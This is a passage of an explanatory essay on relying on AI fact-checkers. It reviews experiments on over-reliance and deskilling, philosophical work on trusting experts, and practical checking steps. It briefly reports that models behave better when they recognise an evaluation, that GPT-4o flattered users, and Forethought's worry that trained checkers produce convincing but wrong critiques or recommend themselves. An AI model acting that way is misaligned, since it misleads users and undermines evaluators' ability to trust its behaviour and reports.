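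The results of a flip test may no longer hold after the company updates the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. When Betley and colleagues added a note to one of their tasks saying that it was an evaluation, the bias shrank on average, so a flip test should look like an ordinary request.

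## Does relying on it weaken the reader's own judgement?

A checker can harm its user's judgement through over-reliance, where she accepts a wrong verdict, or through deskilling, where she gradually gets worse at judging texts without help. Suppose a checker finds nothing wrong with the phone-ban paragraph, and a reader therefore doesn't ask how scores moved in other towns, though she otherwise would have. She has over-relied on the checker. If that question no longer occurs to her after a year of using checkers, she has lost a skill.

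Researchers measure over-reliance by giving people an AI that is sometimes wrong and seeing whether they follow its mistakes. They measure deskilling by taking the AI away and seeing how well people judge without it. One harm can occur without the other. A reader can accept a wrong verdict and still judge just as well alone afterwards. Someone who uses a very accurate checker could lose that skill even if the checker never misled them.

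### Following wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on over-reliance with a total of 1,372 people. Participants had to solve seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In an invented puzzle of the same kind, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs $1, but the correct answer is 50 cents, because if the pen cost $1, the notebook would cost $10, which is only $9 more.

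Participants with access to a chatbot (GPT-4o) could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. The table shows how many puzzles people solved, including those they solved without consulting the chatbot.

| Experiment | Chatbot right | No chatbot | Chatbot wrong |
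|---|---|---|---|
| First (359 people) | 71.0% | 45.8% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward or feedback (212 people) | 68.5% | 42.4% | 30.7% |
| Third, with reward and feedback (238 people) | 81.0% | 64.2% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

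The 79.8% overstates the damage, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by 25.2. With an equal mix of the two, people with the chatbot would solve about 51% of the puzzles, which is more than the 46% that people solved alone. If they reacted in the same way to a better or worse chatbot, they would break even when it was right with probability p:

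71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8, so p ≈ 0.36

A chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time would therefore have helped on these puzzles. That threshold is low because most people did badly on their own. A wrong verdict does more harm to a reader who knows the subject well, because that reader is more likely to have been right without it.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. This reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people under time pressure who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. A hurried reader may gain a lot from a good checker but is unlikely to catch its mistakes.

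In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still did much worse than people did without it (45.5% against 64.2%). The 64.2% figure is rough because it comes from a single puzzle per person. Shaw and Nave also introduced the reward and the feedback together, so it's unclear which helped. If it was the feedback, people who use checkers may not see the same improvement, since they seldom find out right away whether a verdict was correct.

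People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer. These findings all come from short puzzles with one right answer, and readers may be more or less careful with an article.

### Giving up "I don't know"

When there is little evidence about a claim, it may be best to have no opinion, but AI seems to make people less willing to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested 3,132 people on small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The study deliberately used questions that its AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

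In the first of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined only 6%. In the last, the AI's advice appeared automatically, much like the AI summaries above search results, and people declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. In another experiment, access to the AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

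Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with access to the AI consulted it slightly less often and got 17% right, compared with 33% for those without AI.

These experiments don't measure how often a checker misleads people in practice, because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a model that would fail. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, answered many of the same questions correctly. But people are in a similar position when they ask a checker about breaking news or a contested claim. If it gives a verdict when nobody knows the answer yet, the user will probably adopt it and feel sure of it.

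### Trust in AI and human fact-checkers

A study led by researchers at Penn State University suggests that people are no warier of a verdict from an AI than of one from a person. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 American adults news headlines in simulated social media posts. A label on each post attributed the fact-check to either an AI or human fact-checkers. The fact-check cited contradicting evidence, pointed out suspicious wording or gave no explanation.

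McVerry (2026) reports in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that participants trusted the two about equally. They assumed that AI is objective and precise, which raised their trust in it, and that it lacks human judgement, which lowered their trust by roughly as much. They thought AI was better at spotting telltale signs in the wording, and humans were better at piecing together evidence from several sources.

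Both assumptions are about machines in general and don't depend on how often this fact-checker has been right, so trust based on them is a poor guide to when to accept a verdict. Explanations could be a better guide. Participants preferred fact-checks that came with an explanation, and they understood those that cited evidence better than those that pointed to wording. However, citing evidence also made them more likely to think that the AI lacked the necessary judgement. The study measured trust, so it doesn't show whether participants would have noticed a wrong fact-check.

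### A month of judging news with a chatbot

Researchers have to test people without AI to see whether they lose the skill itself. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), the MIT Media Lab study that found people were better at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help, also included such a test. Its 67 participants attended three sessions over four weeks. At each session, they first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o with Google search and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

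Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. But on the new items that people judged alone at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Participants had already used the chatbot before the week 0 measurement, although Conner-Simons, in MIT's own account of the study, calls the drop a decline "compared to before the study started".

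Accuracy at the start of a session is a better measure of lasting skill, because participants had then gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but this was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so participants may have lost a serious amount of skill or none. Conner-Simons mentions that the study used few news items and recruited only in the United States and Britain, but leaves out this result and several more important limits.

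The decline at the end of the sessions was confined to fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to trust the AI became less vigilant. But if they had simply become more inclined to believe everything, their accuracy on real items should have risen, and it stayed about the same.

The chatbot was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items before the study and removed the 6 it misjudged. With those items included, the gain from using it would probably have been smaller. Participants might have stayed more alert if they had caught it making mistakes.

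The most serious limit, which Rani and colleagues acknowledge, is the lack of a control group. Nobody went through the same three sessions without AI, so it isn't clear that the chatbot caused the decline. People may have been bored by the third session, or the later items may have been harder. The results also exclude 38 of the 105 people recruited, who dropped out or failed attention checks.

The study better supports its more modest conclusion, that talking to a chatbot doesn't teach people to recognise fake news. Participants showed no improvement, though by the start of the last session they had discussed only eight items with the chatbot. Yet over the month, 18 of the 67 went from doubting the chatbot to believing it had taught them something.

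Conner-Simons reports that a fifth of participants were "Dependency Developers", who gradually came to accept the AI's guidance passively. This category is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the paper quotes one participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" as an example of both this group and the "Growing Skeptics", who became more critical of the AI.

Rani and colleagues also looked at whether the chatbot's conversational style mattered. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When it gave the answer at the start, people tended to do worse on the fake items they judged before talking to it (−0.31). In MIT's account, one of the researchers concludes that an AI that gives people the answer encourages them to rely on it, while one that asks them questions helps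 them learn.

These correlations are exploratory. The researchers tested up to 21 conversational strategies against three measures of accuracy, which could produce about three "significant" results by chance. The chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Not every kind of question went with better results, since asking people how confident they were had one of the strongest negative correlations with their later accuracy (−0.42). The correlations are still a good reason to run a proper experiment on tools that question the reader.

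### Experiments with a control group

In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), participants answered five reading comprehension questions, either alone or with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. Participants who had never had the AI got 89% right, while those who had just lost it got 76% right and skipped more questions (8% against 1%).

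The same thing happened with fractions, but the difference was smaller. In the better controlled of two experiments, people who had lost access to the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. How people had used the AI seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but they had done about equally well on an earlier test.

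A quarter of an hour is too short to lose the ability to read, so the AI group had probably practised less, or made less effort once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels harder than before. Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. The experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use.

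*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar experiment with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. The paper concludes that whether people use AI may matter less than how much they think for themselves while they have it. The same would apply to reading, where someone who forms her own view of an article before opening the checker's report still gets practice in judging it.

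### Evidence from colonoscopy

Medicine has longer studies of people doing their real jobs. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, which are growths in the bowel, and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4%. The study had no control group, so differences in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

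A Norwegian trial with a stronger design found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
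|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group had become significantly better or worse at working alone. They note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second three months, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling may therefore be real but temporary. That would hardly reassure someone who uses a checker every day, because her situation is more like that of the Polish doctors.

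The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced ones were still learning, and about 17 months passed on average between their first and third phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Looking for polyps on a screen is also quite different from judging an argument, and is more like noticing a suspicious image than asking what an author has left out.

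### When a lost skill matters

Relying on AI can be the sensible choice. Suppose a reader judges about 70% of a certain kind of claim correctly, and her AI checker about 90%. If she always accepts its verdict, she will misjudge about 10% of these claims instead of 30%. Some of those errors will be ones she wouldn't have made herself, and an experiment that counted only those would make her reliance look like a mistake. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Following good advice wouldn't have revealed a problem, so Marcoccia and colleagues used an AI that was nearly always wrong.

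Losing a skill also matters only if the person will need it. Few people suffer because they can no longer do long division. Experts made a similar point about the Polish study in comments to the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers scientists' reactions to new research. One noted that AI still finds more cancers overall, which some people would consider all that matters. But the same expert added that a biased, unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a huge number of patients.

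A reader will need her own judgement for everything she doesn't check. Most people see many more claims in a day than they would ever give to a checker, and they decide what to believe, and what to check, by themselves. The figures from Rani and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what that means. Suppose the chatbot adds 21.3 points of accuracy on the share s of claims that a reader checks with it, and that using it costs her 15.3 points on the rest. She comes out ahead if:

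21.3s > 15.3(1 − s), so s > 0.42

She would have to check at least 42% of the claims she meets. If the true decline is the 6.8 points measured at the start of the sessions, the threshold falls to 24%, which is still more than most people would check. If there is no lasting decline, using the chatbot is always worthwhile. These figures are only as reliable as the study they come from, but they show how much the result depends on whether the decline is real.

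The reader also needs her own judgement to supervise the checker. If she can't judge a text alone, she is less likely to notice a wrong verdict, so losing the skill would lead to more over-reliance. This applies especially to omissions, which checkers often miss. If she stops asking what a text leaves out, her checker may not do it for her. It is much safer to let the checker look up a date.

Children who rely on an agent may never learn to judge arguments themselves. Liu and colleagues argue that reading comprehension and fractions are worth learning even though a machine can do them, because more advanced skills such as critical reasoning and algebra depend on them. An adult who has judged arguments for thirty years already has the skill, and may be able to refresh what she has lost. Rani and colleagues cite research in which lessons on informal fallacies made people better at detecting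 fake news, so at least part of the skill can be taught.

### A study that would settle it

No study so far combines a control group, months of use and texts like the ones people usually read. Such a study could randomly assign people to three groups that read the same articles every week for six months. One group would have no AI, one would have a checker that gives verdicts, and one would have a checker that asks questions first. The articles should include weak arguments and misleading omissions as well as false claims, and the researchers should leave in the items that the checker gets wrong.

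Everyone would judge new texts alone at the start, during the six months, at the end, and again a month after the two checker groups had stopped using AI. The researchers would assign the test texts to these dates at random, so that harder texts at the end wouldn't be mistaken for a loss of skill. Half of the texts should be sound, so that readers who had only become more suspicious of everything wouldn't score as better judges.

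Such a study wouldn't have to be enormous. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5² ≈ 141

That makes 423 people in total. If as many dropped out or failed attention checks as in the MIT study, the researchers would need to recruit about 660, roughly half as many as Liu and colleagues recruited for their three short experiments.

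If the group that received verdicts did no worse than the control group at the end of the six months, there would be much less reason to worry about deskilling, at least for adults. If it did worse but caught up within a month, its members had probably got used to making less effort. If it was still behind after a month, the skill itself would have declined. A final round in which everyone received some wrong verdicts would show whether the people who had lost the most skill were also the most likely to accept the wrong ones.

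## When should you take its word, and how should you use it?

Long before AI checkers existed, people relied on doctors, mechanics and scientists whose work they couldn't check. Philosophers have argued about when this is reasonable, and much of what they concluded applies to AI too, though one common argument for trusting other people doesn't.

### Believing without having the reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburetor. He could look into any one of them but not all of them, and he argues that these beliefs can still be rational. If a doctor has good reasons to believe something, and her patient has good reasons to believe that she has them, then the patient has good reasons to believe it too. The patient's evidence is about the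 doctor, such as her training and the tests she ran, not the disease.

Hardwig points out that if it were irrational to rely on claims you haven't checked yourself, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. This would apply to scientists too. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data alone. Many of its authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

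Hardwig also argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is a good one. He allows exceptions when the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. When experts disagree, he thinks a layperson should suspend judgement if she can.

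Hardwig argues that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a checker reports from the council's minutes that two of Lindmoor's schools banned phones four months late, the reader can follow the chain to the clerk who wrote the minutes. She can't do that when a model answers from memory. Hardwig also ties expertise to sustained, systematic inquiry, so a verdict after one quick search deserves less deference than one after an hour of reading, even from the same model.

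Hardwig holds that the patient has no evidence about the disease itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees with him about how much people depend on experts but rejects this claim. The dispute affects what a reader should do when she disagrees with a checker. If the checker's verdict is evidence like any other, she can weigh it against what she already knows.

### Should its verdict replace your own?

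The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks it is wrong to weigh a real authority's belief against your own reasons. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, explains her "preemption" thesis, which holds that an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons on the question rather than adding to them. A person may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that believing them is more likely to give her a belief that survives her own reflection than working it out herself.

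Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities too, so the idea could extend to an AI checker. Someone who guesses it's 9°C outside and then reads 4°C on a good thermometer believes the thermometer instead of settling on 6 or 7.

Her argument for trusting other people is harder to extend to a language model. She argues that we can't avoid trusting our own faculties, and that other people's faculties are much like ours, so consistency requires us to trust them too. Baril doubts that this works even for people. If you trusted yourself only because someone would give you a cupcake for it, you would have no reason to trust a person with similar faculties. The argument certainly doesn't work for a language model, which doesn't reach its answers the way people do. We trust a thermometer because its readings keep turning out right, and we need the same kind of evidence for a checker.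 We need it separately for each job, because a checker that is excellent with dates may be poor at noticing omissions.

Other philosophers reject preemption as a general rule. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) objects that it gives problematic results, especially when the person and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that we should neither always replace our reasons with an authority's nor always add the authority's reasons to ours. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people would still have towards experts if the preemption thesis is wrong. Baril adds that for some people, working out their own moral and religious beliefs may be part of living well. Whether parents should decide what their children read is a question of that kind, so someone reading an essay about it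 has reason to think it through herself, even if a checker's answer would be better than hers.

### When you and the checker disagree

Simple numbers show how far Zagzebski is right. Suppose a checker gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right 90% of the time. A reader is right 70% of the time on her own, and the two make their errors independently. Out of 100 claims, they would do this well:

| | Checker right | Checker wrong |
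|---|---|---|
| Reader right | 63 | 7 |
| Reader wrong | 27 | 3 |

The reader and the checker disagree about 34 claims, and the checker is right about 27 of them, or 79%. If the reader accepts every verdict, she is right about 90 claims. If she overrides the checker whenever they disagree, she is right about 70, the same number as without the checker.

She should therefore adopt the checker's verdict each time, as Zagzebski recommends, but not always with the same confidence. The checker is right 95% of the time when the two agree (63 times out of 66), but only 79% of the time when they disagree. If she ignored her own view, she would be 90% confident in both cases, so the critics have a point that agreement should make her more confident. A defender of preemption could reply that a good expert has already considered the layperson's reasons, so giving weight to the layperson's view would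 count them twice. That is often true of a doctor who has listened to her patient, but a checker can't take into account what a parent has seen at her child's school unless she mentions it.

Overriding pays only where the reader is more reliable than the checker. If she is right with probability r and the checker with probability c, then:

P(reader is right, given that they disagree) = r(1 − c) / [r(1 − c) + c(1 − r)]

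When she and the checker disagree, she is more likely to be right only if her accuracy, r, is greater than the checker's, c. Suppose 10 of the 100 claims concern her own job, and she is right about 97% of those and 67% of the rest. When she and the checker disagree about her job, she is right 78% of the time. If she overrode it only on those claims, she would be right about 90.7 claims, instead of the 90 she would get by always accepting its verdict. But if she also overrode it on 10 other claims that she wrongly treated as her speciality, her total would fall to 88.4.

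Looking into the disagreements is much better. Suppose she opens the sources for those 34 claims and settles 95% of them correctly. She is then right about 63 + 0.95 × 34 ≈ 95 claims, and has roughly halved her errors by investigating only a third of the claims. She still misses the 3 claims that both get wrong, because no disagreement prompts her to check them.

All of this assumes that the reader's errors are independent of the checker's. If both relied on the same misleading article, for instance, the reader might make every error the checker makes. Both would then be wrong about the same 10 claims. The checker would be right whenever they disagreed, but when they agreed they would be right only 70 times out of 80, or 87.5%. A reader who looks at the verdict before making up her mind is likely to create this kind of dependence.

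### How to tell whether a checker deserves trust

In practice, a reader doesn't know that her checker is right 90% of the time. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could judge the reliability of human experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

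A novice usually can't judge an expert's argument directly, because she can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise. But he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show debating skill. This matters even more with chatbots, because a model can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection within seconds. A checker's evidence, however, is often easier to judge than a doctor's. For example, anyone who opens Lindmoor's school report can read the footnote about the new test.

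Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they aren't independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so asking a second follower tells you nothing new. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Even if the second expert sometimes disagrees, his agreement adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong.

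Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a model that is right 90% of the time judges it true. The probability that it is true is now 90%. The table shows the probability when a second model agrees.

| Second model | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equally accurate | 90% | 10% | 98.8% |
| Shares many of the first model's errors | 95% | 50% | 94.5% |
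| Copies the first model | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The second model is about 90% accurate in every row, so you can't tell from its accuracy alone how much weight to give its agreement. Current models probably belong in the middle row, since a panel of nine models in an earlier test was worth only about two independent votes.

A checker's benchmark scores are the closest thing it has to credentials. Unlike a medical degree, which covers a broad field and lasts for decades, a score applies only to one version of a model on one kind of task. Scores can differ widely even on similar tasks. In two tests from the same month of 2026 that asked models to find planted methodological errors, the best models found 99% of them in one and 60.5% in the other.

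Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a review of studies on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Anyone can find out which company makes a checker and be careful when the text is about that company. A flip test can then show whether the bias is real. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because experts' colleagues will then confirm their mistakes. The eight models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested on controversial topics all leaned the same way, so asking a second model might not reveal the slant.

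Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today can judge a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and check. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. But track records are often unavailable, as when a juror can't collect the records of two expert witnesses.

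This is the test a checker can most easily meet. A reader can give it 20 claims she already knows to be true or false and see within minutes how many it gets right. If it gets all 20 right, it is probably at least 86% accurate on claims of that kind, because a checker that was 86% accurate would get all 20 right only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions how far Goldman's approach can help novices, although it accepts that novices have extremely poor prospects of settling the issue themselves. The paper is about human experts who disagree, whom novices can rarely test this way.

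### When everyone asks the same checker

Relying on the same checker can make each reader more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose 25 parents, each right 70% of the time, vote on whether a claim in a letter from the school is true. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. If they all accept the answer of a checker that is right 90% of the time, each parent is right 90% of the time, but so is the majority, and nobody disagrees when the checker is wrong.

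The real difference is probably smaller, because parents read the same newspapers and repeat each other's opinions, so their errors aren't independent. Textbooks and news agencies have also spread errors to millions of people at once. A shared checker has the advantage that its maker can correct an error for all users as soon as somebody finds it. It is unclear how many false beliefs users of popular checkers now share.

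Still, a friend's agreement shouldn't reassure a reader if both asked the same checker, because the friend, like the guru's follower, adds no independent evidence. A committee or newsroom can preserve some independence by having people write down their own verdicts before anyone opens the checker, or by giving them different checkers.

### Questions with no answer key

Track records only help when the right answer eventually becomes known. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* discusses cases where it doesn't. Coding agents have become so good partly because developers can easily check whether code works, and forecasts can be scored after the event. But nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a critique has found what is really wrong with an essay or merely sounds perceptive.

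Developers can train agents on people's ratings of their critiques, but if people prefer critiques that sound convincing, training will produce convincing critiques whether or not they are right. AI judges would be cheaper than human judges, but a mistake in the first judge could grow as later systems learn from it. Forethought calls the possible result epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth and nobody notices.

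Forethought mainly worries about a future in which AI does most of the work of building such tools, so the severe version is a prediction. A mild version has already happened with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI blamed on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

It may never be possible to look up whether a critic of phone bans weighed children's freedom correctly against their test scores. A reader can test whether the checker quotes accurately, holds both sides to the same standard and finds errors she has planted. But a checker could pass all three tests and still judge poorly which objection matters most. On a contested question, it is reasonable to use the checker to collect objections and sources, but not to let it decide who is right. Hardwig gives similar advice for when experts are divided.

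Forethought's other main worry is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use, so a mediocre checker that arrives early could be hard to displace, particularly if it recommends itself over its rivals. Forethought considers this the central danger for tools that track misinformation. It wants outsiders to be able to inspect how such tools work, and suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of them, which costs less than building a rival. For an individual, the risk of lock-in is a reason to choose a checker that shows its searches and sources.

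### When to take its word

A reader can take the checker's word on a settled fact that a search can confirm, if she has no special knowledge of it and little depends on the answer. Suppose 10% of the checker's verdicts on such facts are wrong. If acting on a wrong verdict would cost her $5, the expected loss is 50 cents, which isn't worth ten minutes of checking. If it would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $500, and she should check.

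An agent's verdict deserves more caution when it concerns breaking news, a prediction, or whether an argument is any good. A report that finds no faults also deserves caution, because the agent may have missed some.

For a text that matters, these steps address the main weaknesses of AI checkers. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but some evidence supports most of the steps.

1. Form a view first. Before asking the checker anything, write down in a sentence or two whether the argument convinces you and where it seems weakest. This keeps your errors separate from the checker's, so that a disagreement tells you where to look. It also gives you practice in judging texts, which people in the experiments on reliance seemed to lose when they simply asked for answers.

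2. Ask for the quoted passage behind each flag. The checker should give the exact words it objects to and, if it relies on a source, the exact words there. Search for both. If the words aren't in the text, drop the flag. If they are, read the paragraphs around them, since the author may have answered the objection on the next page. In Goldman's terms, this turns a verdict you would have to accept on trust into an argument you can judge directly.

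3. Ask what is missing, and be specific. Models do badly when asked whether anything is missing in general, so list what a text of this kind ought to contain and ask about each item. Ask also where the checker looked for contrary evidence. "I found none" means little if it ran one search.

4. Use a second model, preferably from another company. Start a new conversation and don't show it the first report, or it may behave like one of the guru's followers. Don't mention your own opinion or whether you wrote the text. A second model usually finds some faults that the first one missed, though both may miss the same ones.

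5. Open the sources of the flags that matter. These are the flags that would leave little of the argument standing if they were correct. For the phone-ban paragraph, open Eastbeck's figures and make sure that its schools really used the same test and had no ban. Do the same wherever the checker contradicts the view you wrote down at the start.

6. Test the checker on a text with errors you planted. Choose a text you know well, preferably one that isn't online, because a model may remember the original of a published one. Make ten changes, such as a wrong number, a reversed comparison and a deleted qualification, and keep a list. Run the checker on the unaltered text too, to see how many false flags it raises. If it finds 7 of the 10 errors, its true recall on errors like yours could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so this test can expose a bad checker but can't rank two good ones. Repeat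 it when the maker releases a new model.

The sixth step comes last because you don't need to do it for every text. It may not be worth the trouble for someone who reads one important article a month, but someone who uses a checker at work every day should do it early.

### Tools that question the reader

Some developers have built tools that leave the verdict to readers and are meant to make them think harder about the text. There is still little evidence that these tools work.

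*Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that underlines possible fallacies in news articles and labels them tentatively ("This may be an example of..."). According to Arizona State University, where the researchers built it, a reader who clicks on a flag can get three layers of help. The first explains why the reasoning may be misleading, the second gives evidence and counterarguments, and the third warns of similar tricks the reader may meet later. The third layer draws on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weak form of a misleading argument makes people more resistant to stronger ones.

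Fifty people who tried Skeptik gave it average ratings of 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5 for finding fallacies, marking them and helping readers respond. Fan and colleagues also ran it on 3,825 articles that a media-rating company had scored for reliability, and it flagged more fallacies per 1,000 words in the less reliable ones (a correlation of −0.30). They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the flagged fallacies are real.

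One of the study's own examples suggests that some of Skeptik's flags are wrong. In an article from *The Economist* about changes to the Iowa caucuses, the local party meetings that begin the American presidential primaries, Skeptik flagged a passage about an app that failed in 2020 as a red herring, a distraction from the real issue. But the failure delayed the results, which is an obvious reason to change the system, so the passage seems relevant. The study didn't test whether readers judged articles better with Skeptik than without it.

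In *Iffy-Or-Not*, Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) tested an extension that highlights possible fallacies, suggests searches and offers questions to think about. Eighteen people each read one Reddit thread with the extension and another without it, and wrote notes to warn future readers about dubious passages. They started an average of 4.06 searches with the extension and 2.89 without it, and looked at more results when they used it.

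But many of those results were short summaries. With the extension, people opened about 1.6 web pages, including the references it offered, compared with 2.6 without it. Lim and colleagues didn't test whether that difference was significant, but the extension, which was meant to encourage investigation, may have led people to stop at the summary. People were about equally satisfied with their notes either way.

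Three of the 18 participants said they had assumed a passage was false because the extension had flagged a fallacy in it. Another worried that readers would assume any text without a highlight was accurate. One didn't want more questions and told the researchers, "Just freaking solve it." The extension ran on a small model, Llama 3 8B, and a newer one would probably raise fewer false flags.

Socratic tutoring puts the questions into a conversation. Shi and colleagues built LFTutor, which debates a fallacious text with someone who believes it. At each turn it splits the person's reply into claim, grounds and warrant, and looks for a missing or weak part. It then explains the flaw, asks for evidence, challenges an assumption or offers a rebuttal. A second model checks that the tutor's reply does what it should. Without that check, the share of simulated debates in which the tutor properly asked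 for evidence fell from 96% to 55%.

Twenty people debated with both LFTutor and a plain chatbot told to act as a teacher. They rated LFTutor significantly better on eight of nine measures, including helpfulness (4.15 against 3.35 out of 5). One reason was that LFTutor stuck to its position. In debates with a simulated student, it did so 87.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the plain chatbot. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether people were better at recognising fallacies afterwards.

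A tutor that holds its ground is helpful only when it is right. LFTutor assumes from the start that the text is fallacious, and participants in the trial debated two texts they had judged logically valid. If a checker mistakenly flagged a sound argument and passed it to such a tutor, the tutor would talk the reader out of a correct judgement.

A reader can get much of the same benefit from an ordinary chatbot by asking it to question her about an article, one question at a time, before it gives its view. It helps if she also asks for questions about passages it considers sound, so that a question isn't itself a hint that something is wrong.
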